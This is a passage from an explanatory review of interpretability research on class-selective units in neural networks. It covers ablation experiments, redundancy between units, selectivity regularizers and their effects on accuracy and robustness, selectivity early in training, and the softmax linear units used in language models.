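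Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, so 38% is far above chance. But some classes may be the worst-hit class for many units, and a classifier could score well just by predicting those. Always guessing the most common worst-hit class would be a better baseline, but Zhou and colleagues don't report its score.

### When the preferred class is not the damaged class

Martin did include that baseline when he repeated the experiment on a smaller network. The network had 704 hidden units in five layers and classified CIFAR-10 images into ten classes with 76% accuracy. He removed each unit in turn and compared the class that its removal damaged most with the class for which the unit was most selective, as measured by the SI, precision among the top 100 images and maximum informedness.

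Removing a unit did the most damage to the class it was most selective for in only 19% of units when selectivity was measured by the SI or by informedness, and in 16% when it was measured by precision. Chance is about 10%. Removing the most damaging unit, in the second layer, made the network miss 77% of the deer it had recognised before, but all three measures rated that unit as most selective for horses. A classifier trained to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity scores was right for 23% to 32% of units, while always guessing the most common worst-hit class was right for 48%.

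Martin's damage scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because he divides the drop in accuracy by the class's original accuracy. A fall from 60% to 45% counts as 25% for him and as 15 points for Zhou and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement between selectivity and damage may be noise. Of the 704 units, 512 are in the last hidden layer. Removing one of these reduced the number of correctly classified images in the worst-hit class by about 1%, or roughly nine images. With so few images, chance can easily determine which of the ten classes is hit hardest.

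Martin also found that the drop for the worst-hit class had a correlation of 0.89 with the drop in overall accuracy, so units whose removal badly hurt one class mostly hurt many classes. Some correlation is inevitable with ten classes, because a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 2.3 points. To find units that mainly affect one class, he also measured the share of all the losses that fell on a single class. By this measure, the worst-hit class matched the class the unit was most selective for in 28% to 31% of units, which is better but still a minority.

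He then counted a unit as specialised if removing it lost more than 5% of one class's correct images and that class accounted for more than half of the losses. Only 36 units qualified, about 5% of the network. The class each unit was most selective for was the damaged one in only 13 cases by the SI, 15 by informedness and 9 by precision. Noise is a much weaker explanation for the mismatch here, because removing these units does substantial damage. Their average SI was 0.15, compared with 0.44 for the whole network, but that comparison again mixes layers, since most units with a high SI are in the last layer, where removing one unit does little.

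Martin suggests that his network had less need for specialized units because it had more units per class than AlexNet. By his count, AlexNet has 9,568 units, or about 26 for each kind of place, while his network has 70 per class. His network also used batch normalization, and Zhou and colleagues found that with this, removing a single unit does less damage to the class it affects most.

Results from other networks are also mixed. Martin describes an experiment in which Bowers and colleagues removed 33 units selective for particular letters from recurrent networks that recalled lists of words. Accuracy fell by at most 2% on words without the letter and by 25% on average on words with it. Two of the units were essential for every word with their letter, while eight made no difference. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing 26 units that an audio model used for both classical music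 and jazz did more targeted damage than removing random units, and it improved recognition of country and pop. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found less targeted damage in a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. In the deeper half of the network, removing the pattern of activations most correlated with a class hurt a randomly chosen other class more than the class itself. That test used only ten images from each class.

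### Two copies of the same unit

One version of the first section's toy network could lose either of its two units but not both. Such redundancy can also distort comparisons between units. In a made-up layer, for example, two units are exact copies that respond to beds, and a third responds to indoor scenes.

| Picture | Bed unit 1 | Bed unit 2 | Indoor unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 10 | 10 | 6 |
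| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the bedroom score is the sum of the two bed units' activations, the kitchen score is the indoor unit's activation, and the beach score is always 3. The network picks the class with the highest score and is right every time. The SI is 1 for each bed unit and 0.33 for the indoor unit.

If you remove one of the two bed units, bedrooms still score 10 as bedrooms and 6 as kitchens, so the network still classifies them correctly. If you remove the indoor unit, the network classifies every kitchen as a beach. Single-unit ablation therefore makes the most selective units appear to matter least. But if you remove both bed units, the network classifies every bedroom as a kitchen, which is as many errors as removing the indoor unit causes.

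Amjad and colleagues consider a pair of identical units. Mutual information with the class would rate both as important, although the network could do without either if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted. Removing the units one at a time, with that adjustment, would therefore make neither appear important.

If two units are each on or off at random, and the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on, each unit's mutual information with the class and its class selectivity index are both 0. But if you fix either unit at zero, the network can only guess. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) tested small networks trained on logical rules of this kind. Removing units that were informative mainly in combination with others did more damage than removing the rest.

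The same networks were more redundant when they were trained with dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of AlexNet that dropped half of the fifth layer's feature maps at each step. Removing a single map from that layer did far less damage to its worst-hit class than in the original network, and fewer maps matched a concept people can name. Removing fourth-layer maps did more damage than before. How much a single unit matters therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on what the unit responds to.

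### Removing several units at once

If some units are copies of others, removing one at a time can hide their importance, so researchers can remove units in groups. Zhou and colleagues did this for one class at a time with a greedy search. At each step, they removed the fifth-layer unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, from an average of about 50%. Removing units in random order barely changed accuracy.

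The greedy search picks the most damaging of about 250 units at every step, so if it uses the same images on which the damage is measured, some of the gap between it and the random order will be due to luck. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* avoids this by ranking the units on training images and measuring the damage on held-out images. It used a VGG-16 trained on scenes and tested how well the network told one class from all the others, so chance accuracy was 50%.

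Accuracy on this test was 81.4% for ski resorts. It fell to 64.0% without the four most important units in the last convolutional layer, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and to 53.5% without the top 20. Overall accuracy on the 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four units and 7% without the 20. Removing the other 492 units instead left the ski resort score at 77.7%, although the network could no longer recognise most other classes.

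The same experiment gave similar results for the other scene classes, which is strong evidence that each class depends mainly on a small group of units, but those units aren't necessarily selective for the class. The units that best matched a concept were the ones that mattered for many classes, which makes sense if a snow detector also helps the network recognize igloos and ice rinks.

### Removing units in order of their scores

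Amjad and colleagues ablated units cumulatively because they expected redundancy to hide the effect of removing just one. Units with high class information or selectivity seemed unimportant when they ranked units from all layers together, but mattered more than other units when they ranked each layer separately. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) attributes the contrast between single-unit and cumulative results to redundancy. Redundancy is only part of the explanation, since Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation with both rankings.

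Their explanation involves both depth and redundancy. Units in the second layer of the MNIST networks carried more information about the class than units in the first, but many of them were redundant, so the network still worked without them. Units in the first layer carried little class information individually, but the second layer depended on them. With dropout, nearly every first-layer unit scored below every second-layer unit, so removing the lowest-scoring units first emptied the first layer, and the network failed.

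Redundancy varied between layers in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, which had 500 units, the network lost this ability only after about 250 of the highest-scoring units were removed, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

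The positive relationship within layers was weak in networks with batch normalization and in networks whose units used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. In the second layer of networks trained on pictures of clothing, removing the least selective units did more harm than removing units at random. One possible reason is that many units in a layer may be selective for the same easy class, so keeping only the most selective units would preserve that class redundantly and lose the others.

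Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units singly and in pairs from a network small enough to examine unit by unit. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it classified 94.6% of MNIST digits correctly. Removing single first-layer units had very different effects:

| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on classes |
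|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points lost on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly damaged 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest to describe, but removing it did much less damage overall than removing unit 12, which the network uses for many digits. Meyes and colleagues found a predictor of damage that doesn't involve selectivity. The more the distribution of a unit's incoming weights had changed from its random starting state, the more accuracy fell when the unit was removed. This held in most of 20 further networks.

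Removing some pairs of units did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. In one case, the network misread more than half of the sixes only when both units were gone. Meyes and colleagues take such cases as signs that the two units represent the same features. That may be true, but units with different roles can produce the same result, because the network's answer changes only when another class gets a higher score. If the right class leads by 10 points and each of two unrelated features contributes 6 points to that lead, the answer becomes wrong only when both are lost.

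### The limits of removing groups

Searching for hidden redundancy quickly becomes impractical. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million sets of three. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) predicts the effects of removing neurons from a roundworm. Among 33,410 pairs of neurons that were harmless to remove individually, it predicted harm from removing both neurons in only 57. It also predicted harm from removing 46 sets of three in which no pair was harmful to remove. Testing only pairs would miss these sets, and testing a random sample of pairs would probably miss almost all the harmful combinations.

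Redundancy also varies between networks that do the same task. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in models that answer questions about pictures. In one model, 85.5% of the answers that changed when a group of heads was removed did not change when any single head was removed. In another, the figure was 35.3%.

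Researchers can't simply add up the effects of removing single units to predict the effect of removing a group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the two in a language model. Removing a group of 100 neurons usually did harm, but the summed effects of removing the same neurons one at a time were slightly beneficial in all 50 groups. These sums aren't firm evidence, because the typical single effect was about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. The ranking of single neurons was also close to random, with a correlation of only 0.059 between two halves of the data.

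One alternative is to remove a feature's direction from the whole layer, and so from every unit that carries it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) compared this with ablating a single unit that separates grammatical words, such as "the", from words with content. Ablating the unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the direction harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Removing a direction tests whether the network uses the feature, but gives little evidence about whether it needs that particular unit.

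Removing a large group of units can also make the task seem to depend on those units more than it does. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the feature maps from one of the two most sensitive layers of a VGG-19, then continued training the later layers. After one pass through the training images, the share of images with the right class among the network's top five guesses was within 1 point of its original value. They repeated the process until they had removed about 80% of the layer's maps, and the network still recovered to within 4 points.

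## Training image classifiers with a penalty or reward on selectivity

To find out whether a network needs selective units to learn a task, researchers have to train separate networks, some free to develop selective units and others discouraged from doing so. Ablation alone can't show this, and continuing training after ablation isn't enough, because a network like the VGG-19 that Meyes and colleagues retrained could develop new selective units to replace the lost ones.

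In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss, the number that training lowers, so that class-selective units would raise or reduce it. They then compared the accuracy of the resulting networks. In Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary for general readers, they compare selectivity to a car's exhaust, which varies with the car's speed but doesn't move it.

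### The selectivity regularizer

The ordinary loss for an image classifier is the cross-entropy. For each image, it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.69 if *p* is 50% and 0.11 if *p* is 90%. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean SI

Researchers call an added term like this a regularizer. If α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training discourages them, and a positive α has the opposite effect. With α = 0, training is unchanged.

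Suppose a network has a mean SI of 0.35 and α is −1, so the penalty adds 0.35 to the loss. Removing all selectivity would lower the loss as much as raising the predicted probability of the correct class from 50% to 71%.

They computed the mean SI in three steps:

1. Compute the SI of each feature map from its class-conditional means, as Morcos and colleagues had done.
2. Average the SI over the maps in each layer.
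3. Average the results over all the convolutional layers.

Averaging within layers first keeps later layers, which have more maps, from dominating the regularizer. Suppose one layer has 64 maps with an SI of 0.1 and another has 512 maps with an SI of 0.7. The mean of the two layer averages is 0.4, but the average over all 576 maps is 0.63. Averaging within layers first also gives each map in the smaller layer eight times as much influence on the regularizer as a map in the larger one. The regularizer leaves out the output layer because each of its units has to respond to one class.

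The SI has the flaws described earlier, but it varies smoothly with a network's weights. Training requires this because each weight is adjusted according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Precision among the top images wouldn't work, since it changes only in jumps, when one image displaces another.

During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the SI on each batch, the group of images that the network processes before each weight update. They measured the selectivity of the trained networks on the whole test set.

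They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training images each. They also trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies with different random seeds.

### What happened to accuracy

Penalizing selectivity improved ResNet18 and did little harm to the other two networks, even when it removed most of their selectivity.

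| Network | Mean SI without penalty | Mean SI with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Up 2 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Down about 1 point |

ResNet18 had an accuracy of 51.57% with ordinary training and 53.60% at α = −1, the best value. Accuracy was significantly higher than with ordinary training at every tested value from −0.1 to −2.5. The gain had disappeared at α = −3, and beyond −3.5, when the mean SI was about 0.10, stronger penalties reduced accuracy further and further.

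The 2-point gain may not come from the loss of selectivity itself. Many regularizers improve accuracy on small datasets by reducing overfitting, and Tiny ImageNet is small. The other two networks didn't gain, and the VGG-16 network lost a little accuracy even with the weakest penalty. Their results are better evidence that a network can perform well without most of its selectivity than that selectivity lowers accuracy.

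Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more than penalizing it did. ResNet18 lost accuracy at the smallest reward tested, α = 0.1, and fell to about 25% at α = 5. When the penalty and reward both had a strength of 2, the penalized network was 6 points more accurate than the rewarded one. ResNet20 lost 5 points by α = 0.7, and VGG-16's accuracy also fell significantly at α = 0.1.

Rare firing inflates the SI, so a network could earn the reward by silencing its units for most images. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether this was the only reason the reward did harm. In ResNet18, units that were silent for at least half of the images exceeded 10% of the total only at α = 10 or more, well above the α at which accuracy dropped. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, most units still responded to over 80% of images.

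Some units in ResNet20 also died, meaning they output zero for every image and could no longer learn. Dead units reduce a network's capacity, which could explain the drop in accuracy. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with a "leaky" version that lets through a fraction of each negative input. No units died in these networks, but rewarding selectivity still severely reduced accuracy.

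They also measured each unit's precision, to check that the regularizer changed more than the SI it was built on. The penalty lowered both the SI and precision. The reward raised precision in ResNet18, but in ResNet20 its effect on precision became inconsistent at high values of α, probably because more units fired rarely, which raises the SI but not precision.

The effects varied with depth. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had almost no effect on ResNet20's. Penalizing it in only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's. This fits the ablation results of Morcos and colleagues, who found that selective units mattered least in the early layers. Rewarding selectivity in the last three layers lowered accuracy in both networks, even though the output layer that follows them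 has to tell the classes apart.

### Checking for selectivity in other directions

A network could satisfy the penalty without giving up any selectivity by moving it from single units to combinations of units. For example, suppose two units respond to two classes as follows.

| Picture | Unit C | Unit D | C − 0.6 × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 10 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Each unit has an SI of 0.25, but the combination in the last column responds only to bedrooms, so its SI is 1. The next layer could easily compute this combination.

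Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. The first uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted combinations of units in one network that match weighted combinations in another. The CCA distance between two layers is 0 if one is just a rotated version of the other. Networks trained identically still differ somewhat because of their different random seeds, so Leavitt and Morcos first measured the distances between pairs of the 20 copies trained with the same penalty. Then they measured the distances between penalized and ordinary networks.

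If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity, the two sets of distances should have been about equal. In ResNet18, the distances between penalized and ordinary networks were larger for every penalty except the weakest (α = −0.1), and in ResNet20 they were larger for every penalty. In both networks, the gap grew with the strength of the penalty.

This shows that the penalized networks aren't just rotated copies of the ordinary ones, but the difference may not lie in selectivity, since any change to training that makes a network learn different features could also increase the distance.

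The second check was to search each layer for the rotation that gave the new axes the highest mean SI. This value was always above the mean SI of the units, but it fell as the penalty got stronger. The penalty therefore also reduced selectivity in directions other than the individual units.

These checks also cover another way to lower the SI, which is to add a constant to a unit's activations that the next layer's bias can cancel. Adding a constant does not change the CCA result, and the search for the best rotation subtracts each axis's lowest value before computing the SI.

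In the last two convolutional layers, though, the best rotation was about equally selective whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers are too close to the output for the penalty to have its full effect. The output layer recognizes classes by adding up weighted activations, so the layers just before it probably need directions that separate the classes.

The search maximizes the average SI over a full set of perpendicular axes, so a layer could have a few very selective directions and still get a low average. If the layer's features are in superposition, no rotation can line up the axes with all of them. The search may also miss the best rotation, so its result may not be the upper bound that Leavitt and Morcos call it.

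### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify images well. Their evidence that it isn't necessary is strong for the networks they trained, particularly ResNet20, which lost only about 2 points of accuracy with a mean SI of about 0.01. With a mean that low, very few units can be selective.

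The result for ResNet18 is a little less clear, because a low mean SI can hide some highly selective units. If 10% of its units had an SI of 0.9 and the rest had an SI of 0.03, the mean would be about 0.12, and the network did as well at that mean as it did with ordinary training. Leavitt and Morcos could rule this out by reporting the distribution of SI across units as well as the mean.

With 200 classes, a unit that responds equally to some classes and not at all to others would have to respond to about 157 of them to have an SI as low as 0.12. The units in the penalized ResNet18 therefore probably respond to almost every class, but more strongly to some than to others. They could still be selective for features that most classes share, such as edges at a particular angle.

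*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that an AlexNet trained with batch normalization had far fewer units that matched a concept people can name than ordinary copies did, but its accuracy was 50.5%, against about 50.0% for the others. It calls interpretability "neither a prerequisite nor an obstacle" to telling classes apart. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reviews this work and also concludes that networks don't need selectivity to perform better.

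The claim that selectivity isn't sufficient is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that some networks with selective units classify images poorly, which few people would have disputed. For example, a network whose units all responded only to goldfish would have a mean SI of 1 but couldn't tell other classes apart. Leavitt and Morcos say more modestly in Facebook AI's summary that selectivity is "no guarantee" that a network will work properly.

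In the experiment, raising selectivity above its usual level did not improve accuracy. However, rewarding the mean SI is a crude way to raise selectivity, because the reward doesn't depend on which classes the units favour. A network can get the full reward even if many units favour a few classes and none favour the others.

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a more specific method in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. Their network learns to assign each feature map to one or a few classes, and a gate lets the map's activation through only for images from those classes. They report that this helps with locating objects in images and detecting images altered to fool the network. Selectivity may therefore be useful for some purposes if the units divide the classes between them, even though a general reward for it lowers accuracy.

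Leavitt and Morcos also suggest that ordinary training gives networks about as much selectivity as they can have without harm. Even the smallest reward for selectivity hurt all three networks, which supports this. But ResNet18 improved when the penalty lowered its selectivity, so either its ordinary level was already too high or, as suggested above, the penalty helped for another reason.

### Noisy images and adversarial attacks

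All of these results are for clean images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same regularizer in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* to study how selectivity affects a network's performance on images altered in two ways. Natural corruptions, such as noise and changes in brightness or contrast, do not depend on the network, while adversarial attacks are small changes computed to make a particular network fail.

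The tests of natural corruption used copies of Tiny ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption and CIFAR-10 with 19, each at five levels of severity. ResNet18's average accuracy on the corrupted images was 13.5% with ordinary training and 17% with a selectivity penalty of α = −2, the best value. Rewarding selectivity made no difference up to α = 1 and lowered accuracy above that. The penalty improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of corruption in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in ResNet50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet20.

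The penalty also raised ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, which could explain some of this gain. But clean accuracy never exceeded 53.60% in the earlier experiments. Based on that maximum, corrupted accuracy was at least 32% of clean accuracy at α = −2, compared with about 26% with ordinary training, so the network did become more robust. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the penalty helped with all kinds of corruption in both networks it tested. When corrupted accuracy was divided by clean accuracy, the penalty helped with 12 of 15 kinds in ResNet18 and 15 of 19 in ResNet20.

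Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. Leavitt and Morcos used two standard attacks. The simpler one changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and the stronger one repeats this in many small steps. For very small changes, the less selective networks did better because they were more accurate to begin with. As the changes grew, the more selective networks did better, except for the two most selective versions of ResNet20, which the reward had already damaged badly.

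A network can also appear to resist such attacks because the attacker's calculation gives misleading directions, a problem known as gradient masking. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos computed attacks on ordinary networks and tested the selective networks on the same altered images. The selective networks still did better when the changes were large, so gradient masking doesn't fully explain their advantage.

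In a third kind of test, Leavitt and Morcos ran ResNet18 and ResNet50 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify with high confidence. They used the 2,957 images from classes that also appear in Tiny ImageNet, and accuracy was similar for every value of α.

#### Why the two kinds of robustness differ

The proposed explanation is about how many units a change in the image affects. Suppose a network's score for a class is the average of 100 units, and noise shifts each unit up or down by 0.1 at random. Most of the shifts cancel, so the score typically changes by only about 0.01. If the score depends on a single unit, the same noise changes it by 0.1. Spreading information over many units therefore protects against random changes, but not against an attacker who can push all 100 units in the same direction.

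Leavitt and Morcos found several differences between the networks that are consistent with this account. They measured the dimensionality of each layer as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality in ResNet18's early layers and throughout ResNet20. Attacks and corruptions also changed the activations of less selective networks in more directions. In the early layers, attacks increased dimensionality much more than corruptions did.

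In selective networks, how strongly units reacted to small changes in the image varied more from image to image and from unit to unit, which may make it harder for an attacker to push many units at once. Small changes to the image altered the outputs of less selective networks more, which directly makes attacks easier.

These measurements offer a plausible explanation for the results but don't test it, because selectivity, dimensionality and sensitivity all changed together when Leavitt and Morcos varied α. To find out whether dimensionality causes the vulnerability, someone would have to change dimensionality while holding selectivity fixed.

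Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training a network to be more robust changes its selectivity. Training with AugMix, which randomly alters the training images to improve robustness, reduced selectivity about as much as a penalty of α = −0.1 or −0.2. Training on adversarial images increased selectivity, and stronger attacks increased it more, once dead units were left out of the average. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that robustness and selectivity affect each other. But both training methods change a network in many ways, so the change in selectivity might not be a result of the robustness.

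### Selectivity in the first epochs

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues studied the start of training to find out why networks develop selectivity if they can do without most of it. They trained ten copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured the SI of their units after every epoch. The network has an initial layer followed by four modules, numbered 4 to 7, each made up of several layers.

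Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it dropped quickly over the next three to five epochs, then slowly settled at about 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. In module 7, the closest to the output, it stayed high, at about 0.7. Ranadive and colleagues also saved the network ten times per epoch and found that the rise came within about the first fifth of the first epoch.

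#### Ablation at different stages of training

Next they ablated units at different stages of training, either most selective first or in random order. They rescaled the accuracy at each stage to make the curves comparable, since a network that has barely started to learn has little accuracy to lose. In modules 4 and 6, ablating the most selective units first did more damage in the early epochs than later, though the trend was less clear in module 5. Ablating units in random order did about the same damage at every stage.

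This suggests that the network relies on selective units more at the start of training. However, in modules 4 to 6, ablating random units did more damage than ablating the most selective ones at every stage, even in the early epochs. In module 7, ablating the selective units did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early selective units are a kind of shortcut. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Near the start of training, when the network is close to computing a weighted sum of its input, later layers could use class information from earlier layers through these connections.

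In support of this, they found that the activations in module 4 were very similar to those in the last module and the output layer during the first few epochs, and much less similar afterwards. But the similarity doesn't show that the later layers use the selective units, because layers joined by skip connections will also look alike if the layers between them have not yet learned to do much.

#### Penalizing selectivity early or late

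Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the early rise matters for learning by penalizing selectivity in modules 4 to 6, starting at different times. They used α = −20, a much stronger penalty than those that had harmed ResNet18 and VGG-16 in the earlier study.

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
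| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Almost the same accuracy as without a penalty |

With a weak penalty (α = −1), starting at epoch 0 instead of epoch 5 made little difference. Starting at epoch 0 was worse at α = −5 and much worse at −10 and −20.

In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, penalizing selectivity from epoch 0 also did more harm than starting at epoch 5. But selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7 of these networks, so the harm can't have come from preventing a rise in modules 4 and 5.

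Rewarding selectivity with α = 10 or 20 in modules 4 to 6 for the first four epochs pushed the SI close to 1 and made accuracy much worse. Milder rewards in all four modules, for four epochs or only one, were also harmful. In the early epochs, both penalized and rewarded networks predicted a few classes too often.

#### What the early penalty does and doesn't show

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that networks need selective units in the early and middle layers during a critical period at the start of training, and that the selective units in a trained network are left over from that period. If they are left over, that would explain why ablating them does so little damage. The claim that they are needed early requires some qualification, because preventing the early rise in selectivity only delayed learning when the penalty stopped after four epochs. Lasting damage required a strong penalty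 throughout training.

The size of the penalty suggests another explanation. An untrained network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. With α = −20, a mean SI of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. At the start of training, the network could therefore lower its loss substantially by making its units respond equally to everything, which would make it harder to learn anything about the images. By epoch 1 the network already has useful features, and losing them would raise its cross-entropy. Ranadive and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a different penalty of similar strength, which would show whether the harm comes specifically from reducing selectivity.

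The batch size may add to the problem. Each batch held 256 images, so it would contain at most 256 of the 1,000 classes, mostly with one image per class. If Ranadive and colleagues computed the penalty on each batch, as the earlier study did, it would have discouraged units from responding strongly to single images, whatever their class. The earlier study's batches for ResNet18 had about 20 images per class. Leavitt and Morcos call applying the regularizer to datasets with many classes an open problem.

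The two studies are compatible. Leavitt and Morcos found that moderate penalties applied from the start of training did little harm, and Ranadive and colleagues found the same for α = −1. A finished network can classify well with very little selectivity, at least outside its last layers. But networks usually pass through a selective stage during training, and a strong penalty that prevents this stage can make them learn much less well. Leavitt and Morcos had seen a hint of this in learning speed. An ordinary ResNet18 took about 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, while some networks with moderate penalties or rewards took as many as 51.

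### Evidence from other kinds of network

Both groups studied only convolutional networks that classify images, and both say their results may not apply to other tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the timing experiment, in which the penalty starts early or late, on another kind of network. Some researchers have tracked selectivity during training without changing it, and their results don't share a pattern.

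*IRIS* (2026) tracked selectivity for edge orientation in a large vision transformer as it learned to match images with captions. Early layers developed this selectivity very early in training, while deeper layers gradually lost it over many epochs. The loss resembles the decline in class selectivity in ResNet50, but *IRIS* did not report a sharp rise before it.

A unit in an image classifier can change what it prefers without changing how selective it is overall. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* followed single units of an AlexNet through training and found two that responded to roads before they came to respond to cars and airplanes. A module's average SI can't show such changes.

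*TopK Language Models* (2025) found that some units in language models became steadily more specialized as training went on, rather than peaking early.

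## Making language-model neurons more or less selective

The selectivity regularizer needs class labels, which ordinary text lacks. Next tokens don't work well as classes, because a unit that responds to French text, for example, has no single preferred next token. Researchers who want more or less selective language-model units therefore use one of two substitutes for class selectivity. One is sparse firing, which they can measure from activations alone. The other is response to a single feature, which they can measure only if people judge the unit or if they built the data themselves and know its features. A unit that fires rarely can still be polysemantic, so changing how sparsely units fire doesn't guarantee a change in how many features they respond to.

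Most of this work concerns the units in a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each unit applies a function, usually GELU, to a weighted sum of the residual stream's components.

### Softmax linear units

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function that makes the units in a layer compete:

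SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

GELU treats each unit separately. Softmax turns all the totals in the layer into shares that add up to 1, with most of that going to the largest totals. Multiplying each total by its share turns totals of 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0.

SoLU penalizes a feature that is spread over many units. Suppose one feature produces the totals (2, 0, 0, 0) and another (1, 1, 1, 1). Both vectors have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has length 0.5. The feature on a single unit is now nearly three times as strong as the other, which favors giving features their own units during training.

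Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers looked at the text snippets that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing which model the unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they marked about 60% of SoLU units as interpretable, against about 35% of ordinary units. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 units from each model, this smaller difference is about five units and could easily be chance.

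Models using SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, directly after SoLU. With this change, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

The LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out pattern to a tenth of its size, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The sum that softmax divides by cancels out, so a model that used *x* × e^*x* followed by LayerNorm would give the same outputs. Competition between units therefore affects only the activations that researchers study, which they record before the LayerNorm.

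Elhage and colleagues suspect that the LayerNorm lets the model carry features through as small activations spread over many units. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blind, so this is informal evidence, but it fits the drop in performance without LayerNorm. They take both findings as moderate support for superposition.

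They later became more pessimistic about their test, because a unit's strongest activations are weak evidence of whether it has one meaning overall. Precision among the top images has the same weakness. SoLU showed that a language model can perform as well with units whose strongest activations look cleaner, but not that it can do without features spread over many units.

### Selective units at no cost in a toy model

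In a real language model, nobody knows the full list of features. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. Each example contained about 8 of 512 possible features. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU units had to recover the original features.

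Their score for a unit is its activation for its favourite feature, divided by the sum of its activations for every feature:

*r* = highest activation for one feature / sum of activations over all features

A unit that responds to one feature scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to two scores 0.5. The second unit's SI would be 0.996 if each feature were a class. Jermyn and colleagues called a unit monosemantic only if *r* was above 0.999.

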